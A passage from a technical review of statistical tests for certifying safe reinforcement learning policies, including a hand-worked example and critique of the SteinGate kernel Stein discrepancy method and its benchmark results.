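With b = 0, the statistic has no tail weighting and is the Cramér–von Mises statistic. A larger b puts more weight on high costs, where 1 − F is small. Hoffmann and Börner recommend b = 1. They prove that when the costs match the reference distribution, the statistic's mean is 1/((2 − b)(3 − b)). This is 1/2 for b = 1 but infinite for b = 2, because one unusually high draw can then dominate the statistic.

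Tail weighting helps, but it still takes a lot of data. Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, simulated three groups, one of which differed from the others only in its tail. With 4,000 observations in total, the Anderson–Darling test detected the difference 62% of the time. With 1,000, it did so hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, and the other two tests stayed near their false-alarm rates at every sample size. (Comparing one sample with a fixed reference is easier than this, since Linden compared samples with each other and gave the observations unequal weights.)

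The Wasserstein distance, which *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) describes as the area between the two distribution functions, also depends on how far the costs have moved. The next table shows the effect of raising the highest of 200 rollout costs from a typical 26 to 300, when the reference is exponential with a mean of 5.

| Statistic | Average value if costs match the reference | Increase when the highest cost becomes 300 |
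|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.06 | practically none |
| Upper-tail Anderson–Darling, b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Wasserstein | 0.44 | 1.3 |

Only the Wasserstein distance changes by much more than its usual size. It also limits how far the tails can differ, because it equals the average gap between matching quantiles. The CVaR of the worst fraction α of rollouts can differ from the reference's by at most the distance divided by α, so a distance of 1 limits the difference to 10 for the worst 10%. This limit holds for the true distance, but the distance measured in a sample leaves out any failure that the sample missed.

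### The kernel Stein discrepancy

Kernel tests compare the averages of many smooth functions at once. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) introduced one that uses the reference only through its score, the slope of its log density:

s(x) = d log p(x)/dx.

For any smooth function f, multiplying s(x)f(x) + f′(x) by the density p(x) gives the derivative of p(x)f(x). So if p(x)f(x) vanishes at both ends of the range, the average of s(x)f(x) + f′(x) under the reference is zero. If the costs come from another distribution, the average is usually not zero for some f. The Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over all functions f of limited size.

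Searching over all those functions sounds hard, but a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two costs are, gives the answer directly. The squared discrepancy is

KSD² = E[u(X, X′)],

where X and X′ are two independent costs of the policy and

u(x, x′) = s(x)s(x′)k + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

With m observed costs, the estimate is the average of u over all m² pairs, including each cost paired with itself.

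Multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change the score. Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, explain that this makes the test useful when nobody can compute that constant or sample from the reference, and the classical tests therefore can't be used. Neither problem arises for a single episode cost with a simple reference, because the evaluator knows F exactly and could use any statistic in the table.

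### SteinGate

SteinGate, which Chemingui and colleagues presented at a conference in August 2026, uses the Stein discrepancy to control training. It takes the place of the fitted tail in an algorithm such as EVO. After each batch of episodes it works as follows:

1. Divide each episode cost by the budget and cap the result at one, which gives x = min(C/d, 1).
2. Find the fraction of episodes at zero, â₀, and the fraction at one, â₁. The second is the counting estimate of the violation probability.
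3. Compare these with the fractions a₀ and a₁ in the reference, using D = max(0, a₀ − â₀) + max(0, â₁ − a₁). Extra violations and missing zero-cost episodes add to D, but changes in the safe direction do not.
4. Compare the remaining costs, those strictly between zero and one, with a Beta(2, 5) distribution, using KSD².
5. Calculate the certificate U = R + λ₁D + λ₂KSD², where R is the risk under the reference. The default weights are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.10.
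6. If U is at most 0.10, update the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, update it only to reduce cost.

CPO carries out the updates. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the switch in step 6 never trades reward against cost within one update.

The Beta(2, 5) distribution has density 30x(1 − x)⁴. With a budget of 25, it peaks at a cost of 5 and has a mean of about 7. Its score is 1/x − 4/(1 − x).

Risk here means the average of a function h that rises from zero to one as the cost increases. The reason for expecting U to be an upper bound on the policy's risk is a short argument. Let f be the function for which s(x)f(x) + f′(x) equals h(x) minus the average of h under the reference. Averaging both sides over the policy's costs gives the policy's excess risk on the right. The left side cannot exceed the size of f times the Stein discrepancy, so

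policy's risk ≤ reference's risk + (size of f) × (Stein discrepancy).

### A certificate worked by hand

In an example with 16 episodes and a budget of 25 per episode, 13 episodes have zero cost, one is a violation, and the other two have costs of 5 and 10. Dividing those two costs by the budget gives x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. The published settings do not include the kernel or the reference's atoms, so this example assumes a₀ = 0.5, a₁ = 0.01 and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2 × 0.2²)).

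The score is 5 − 5 = 0 at x = 0.2 and 2.5 − 6.67 = −4.17 at x = 0.4. The pairs then give:

| Pair of costs | u |
|---|---|
| 5 with itself | 25.0 |
| 10 with itself | 42.4 |
| 5 with 10 (counted twice) | −12.6 |

The average over the four pairs is KSD² = (25.0 + 42.4 − 25.2)/4 ≈ 10.5.

The reference's risk R depends on h. Chemingui and colleagues list two settings for h, 0.5 and 0.02, without printing its formula. The natural reading is a logistic curve centred on half the budget,

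h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 0.5)/0.02)),

which is close to zero for costs below half the budget and close to one above it. The average of h under Beta(2, 5) is then about 0.113.

| Part of the certificate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's risk | average of h under Beta(2, 5) | 0.113 |
| Atoms | 1 × (1/16 − 0.01) | 0.053 |
| Costs in between | 0.10 × 10.5 | 1.05 |
| Total, U | | 1.22 |

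The total is far above 0.10, so the next update would only reduce cost. It is also above one, the highest value that h can take, so it is uninformative as an upper bound on risk. The formula in the paper's main text multiplies KSD² by the fraction of episodes in between, here 2/16, but the pseudocode does not. Including that factor lowers the total to 0.30, which is still above 0.10.

Replacing the violation with another zero-cost episode hardly changes the certificate, because most of it comes from the costs of 5 and 10. But the code contains an exception, which Chemingui and colleagues call an empirical guard. If there are practically no violations and the observed average of h is no higher than R, the code uses that average instead of the certificate. Here the average is 0.0004, so the next update increases reward.

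### What decides the switch

With this reading of h, the certificate can never permit a reward update, because R alone is 0.113, the other terms are never negative, and the limit is 0.10. Only the guard can permit one, when the batch contains no violations and the average of h is at most 0.10. For a batch of 16, that means no episode is above the budget and at most one is clearly above half of it. The Stein discrepancy then has no influence on the decision, and SteinGate in effect counts the episodes above the budget and above a second, lower limit.

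If h were centred on the budget, R would be close to zero and the discrepancy could matter, but it would often still be too large. Each cost paired with itself adds a positive amount to KSD², so the estimate is above zero even for costs drawn from the reference. With 16 episodes, an interior weight of 0.10 and the kernel above, the kernel part of these self-pair terms adds 0.16 to the certificate on average, and the squared scores add more.

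The discrepancy also penalises policies that are safer than the reference. If every episode costs 1, then x = 0.04, the score is 20.8 and KSD² is about 459. Such a policy is about as safe as possible without having zero cost, yet this term alone would make its certificate about 46. The guard prevents this penalty because there are no violations and the average of h is practically zero. Without the guard, the algorithm seems unlikely to work.

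The switch is still a cautious and simple training rule. It reduces cost after every batch that contains a violation, and it needs no tail model. But a rare fault would have little lasting effect on training. If one episode in 1,000 fails, a batch of 16 episodes contains no failure 98% of the time. Training for 10 million steps with 1,000-step episodes takes about 625 such batches, and about ten of them would contain a failure. Each of those ten would trigger an update that reduces cost, but the next batch without a failure could bring reward updates back.

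### Results in training

Chemingui and colleagues trained SteinGate and four other methods for 10 million steps with six random seeds. Each update used 16 episodes of 1,000 steps on the goal tasks and 40 episodes of 500 steps on the circle tasks. The table gives the share of episodes within the budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

| Task | SteinGate | EVO | CPO | Saute | Simmer |
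|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 98.7%, 9.77 | 98.8%, 3.68 | 25.8%, 19.21 | 56.3%, 14.26 | 85.8%, 12.33 |
| CarGoal1 | 99.8%, 12.65 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 25.7%, 22.86 | 57.5%, 17.54 | 69.8%, 15.62 |
| PointCircle1 | 99.2%, 46.15 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 77.5%, 47.16 | 99.2%, 41.25 | 91.5%, 40.80 |
| CarCircle1 | 99.7%, 16.77 | 99.5%, 15.64 | 57.8%, 18.24 | 99.8%, 14.31 | 97.7%, 14.51 |

SteinGate and EVO were almost equally safe on every task. SteinGate's return was 2.7 times EVO's on PointGoal1 and 3.9 times on CarGoal1, but only 4% and 7% higher on the circle tasks. Saute and Simmer had higher returns than SteinGate on the goal tasks, but far more of their episodes exceeded the budget. SteinGate also kept costs lower than two other CPO variants, RCPO and PCPO. Because these methods all use the same kind of policy update, Chemingui and colleagues credit the switch for the difference, which seems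 reasonable.

The comparison with EVO needs more caution. EVO's released code leaves nine settings undocumented, including the sizes of the buffers that hold old samples. Chemingui and colleagues took some values from descriptions in the EVO paper, searched over the rest in what they call limited sweeps, and kept the configuration with the best balance of reward and safety. That is a fair effort, but better settings may exist. Gao and colleagues described EVO's returns as comparable to CPO's, whereas in this rerun they were less than a fifth of CPO's on both goal tasks. (The return in the table counts only episodes within budget, so the two comparisons differ slightly.)

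The experiments also do not measure the instability of GPD fits, the paper's reason for replacing them. They do not refit EVO's tail to repeated samples from one policy or compare the errors of its estimates with those of the certificate. EVO's lower returns may come from an unstable fit, a stable but overly large margin, or the chosen settings. Testing a version of SteinGate that switches based only on the violation count would have shown whether the Stein discrepancy adds anything.

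Chemingui and colleagues varied three other choices:

- **Batch size.** On CarGoal1, they tried 8, 16 and 32 episodes per update. Costs stayed within the limit in every case. Batches of 8 gave more variable results and batches of 32 slightly more cautious policies. The smaller batches also meant more updates, about 1,250 compared with 312, so the test does not isolate the effect of sample size on the certificate.
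- **Budget.** On PointGoal1, average costs settled below budgets of 25 and 40. With a budget of 10, they fluctuated around the limit.
- **Reference.** Replacing Beta(2, 5) with a logit-normal distribution changed little. Beta(1, 10), which expects lower costs, gave similar costs and lower returns.

The guard could explain the last result. It applies only if the observed average of h is no higher than the reference's risk, which is only about 0.001 under Beta(1, 10). In a batch of 16, a single episode with a cost of half the budget raises the average above this, so reward updates become rarer.

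These results are good evidence that SteinGate trains policies with few violations, but much weaker evidence about rare risks. On PointGoal1, about 1.3% of late episodes were still violations, or roughly 150 of the 12,000 across the six runs. An evaluator who wants a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 would reject a policy with that rate.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Clipping hides how severe a violation is, so the certificate can at best limit how often violations happen. It does not bound the CVaR of the original costs.

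The default settings also do not meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires the weight on the Stein discrepancy to be at least one and at least as large as the function f in the argument above, but the default weight is 0.10. For Beta(2, 5), the paper's formula limits the size of f to about 2.7. The code also uses the squared discrepancy, whereas the argument requires the discrepancy itself. Squaring shrinks any value below one, so 0.3 counts as only 0.09.

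A subtler problem is that the proof limits the size of f by its height and slope, but the kernel discrepancy covers only functions whose kernel norm is limited. With a Gaussian kernel, only extremely smooth functions have a finite norm. The f that corresponds to a logistic h is not one of them, so no finite weight makes the argument work.

Suppose these gaps could be closed. The paper's allowance for sampling error has two parts, both multiplied by the weight λ. One of them is at least

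2√(log(6/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 16 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 0.77λ. The total risk allowed is 0.10, so with λ = 1 this one term is nearly eight times the limit. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 960 episodes.

The other part is proportional to the largest possible value of u, which can be large because the Beta score is very large in magnitude near the ends of the range. For a cost of 24 with a budget of 25, the score is about −99 and u is about 9,800. The allowance is then about 15,000λ, even if all 16 episodes have costs strictly between zero and the budget.

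A much simpler calculation avoids both terms. Because h always lies between zero and one, Hoeffding's inequality lets an evaluator bound the risk by averaging h over the episodes and adding √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). With 16 episodes the added term is 0.31, which is also too large, but about 150 episodes would be enough if the observed average were close to zero. The comparison with a reference contributes nothing here, because the risk is an ordinary average that the evaluator can estimate directly. Chemingui and colleagues reject the direct estimate because rare violations make it too variable, but their certificate gets all its information about violations from the same episodes.

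The main safety theorem concerns the policy after the next update. It assumes an update that keeps a margin below the risk limit, while the pseudocode only switches between two kinds of update. The weight must satisfy

λ ≥ M/L,

where M allows for the change in policy and L is a lower confidence bound on the discrepancy from the reference. As the policy approaches the reference, L approaches zero and the required weight grows without limit. The theorem is therefore hardest to apply to the policies that match the safe reference best. With 16 episodes, the sampling errors above are so large that L is almost always zero, and then no weight is sufficient.

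The margin is λL, so choosing λ = M/L makes it equal to M whatever the discrepancy is. As with EVO, any margin of that size would give the same guarantee. M is also large. Over 1,000 steps, if an update moves 1% of the action probability in a typical state, M is 20,000ε, where ε is the largest expected effect of the new policy's action on the risk in any state. M would then fit within a limit of 0.10 only if ε were at most 5 in a million.

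### Blind spots of Stein discrepancies

Some weaknesses come from the discrepancy itself rather than from SteinGate. Unless the reference density falls to zero at both ends of the range, the average that should be zero under the reference is nonzero. *Approximate Stein Classes for Truncated Density Estimation* (2023) gives a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1 as an example that fails this condition. Beta(2, 5) meets it, but Beta(1, 10) has a density of 10 at zero, so even costs that match it perfectly can have a positive discrepancy.

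The same paper describes fixing this by multiplying f by a function that vanishes at both ends, such as x(1 − x). This would help with Beta(2, 5) too, because although the score s(x) is unbounded, x(1 − x)s(x) = 1 − 5x never exceeds 4 in absolute value. The sampling allowance would fall from 15,000λ to about 35λ, which is still too large to be useful with 16 episodes.

A different failure occurs when the reference has well-separated groups of costs. Liu, Duncan and Gandy used a reference with two equal normal components and drew 1,000 observations from only one of them. Once the centres were about six standard deviations apart, the test rejected the reference no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. This happens because the score, which is the slope of the log density, is almost the same within one group whether that group contains 1% or 99% of the probability.

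This matters for policies like the one on HalfCheetah whose episodes split into a low-cost and a high-cost group. If the reference allowed 1% of episodes in the high-cost group, a Stein test might not detect a rise to 30%. SteinGate largely avoids the problem by counting violations separately and using a reference with a single peak for the rest. For other cases, Liu, Duncan and Gandy propose moving some observations between groups at random, in a way that leaves the reference unchanged. The test can then detect a wrong split between the groups, and in some of their experiments the detection rate rose from about 5% to almost 100%.

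The best-known weakness of kernel discrepancies arises in three or more dimensions. Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, proved that with common kernels such as the Gaussian, the discrepancy can then shrink to zero while the sample spreads out and never approaches the reference. They also proved that this cannot happen in one dimension if the reference has sufficiently light tails, so the problem does not affect a single episode cost compared with such a reference. An evaluator who compared three or more kinds of cost at once would have to choose the kernel more carefully, and Gorham and Mackey recommend one that decays slowly with distance.

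The problem returns even in one dimension when the reference has heavy tails. Gorham and Mackey show that if the reference's score is bounded, as it is for Student's t, no kernel that decays to zero with distance is reliable. Suppose n costs lie far in the tail and far from each other. Each pair of different costs then contributes almost nothing, and each cost paired with itself contributes a bounded amount. The squared discrepancy therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a sample made up entirely of catastrophic costs could appear to match the reference.

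Clipping prevents this by keeping every cost between zero and one. Without clipping, even a light-tailed reference is not enough. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) shows that a standard discrepancy can approach zero while the sample's mean or variance stays wrong. The paper also constructs kernels that control these quantities, and those kernels would be a better starting point for a certificate on unclipped costs.

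Large samples create the opposite problem. A reference written as a specification will never match a real policy exactly, so with enough rollouts a test rejects every policy, including safe ones. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) shows that existing kernel tests are not robust to mild departures from the reference, and proposes accepting any distribution within a set distance of it. The evaluator then has to decide how much departure is harmless, and a distance that seems small could still allow rare, high-cost failures.

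Other kinds of robustness would be harmful here. *Robust inference using density-powered Stein operators* (2025) reduces the influence of outliers so that the test result depends mainly on the bulk of the data. In a safety evaluation, the outliers may be the rollouts the evaluator is looking for.

Repeated checking during training also raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test. *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Martinez-Taboada, 2024) develops a version that remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results, using bets like those described for violation counts. It could run alongside training and raise an alarm when costs drift from the reference. An absence of alarms would still not certify the policy because, as with a single test, there may be too few rollouts to reveal a difference.
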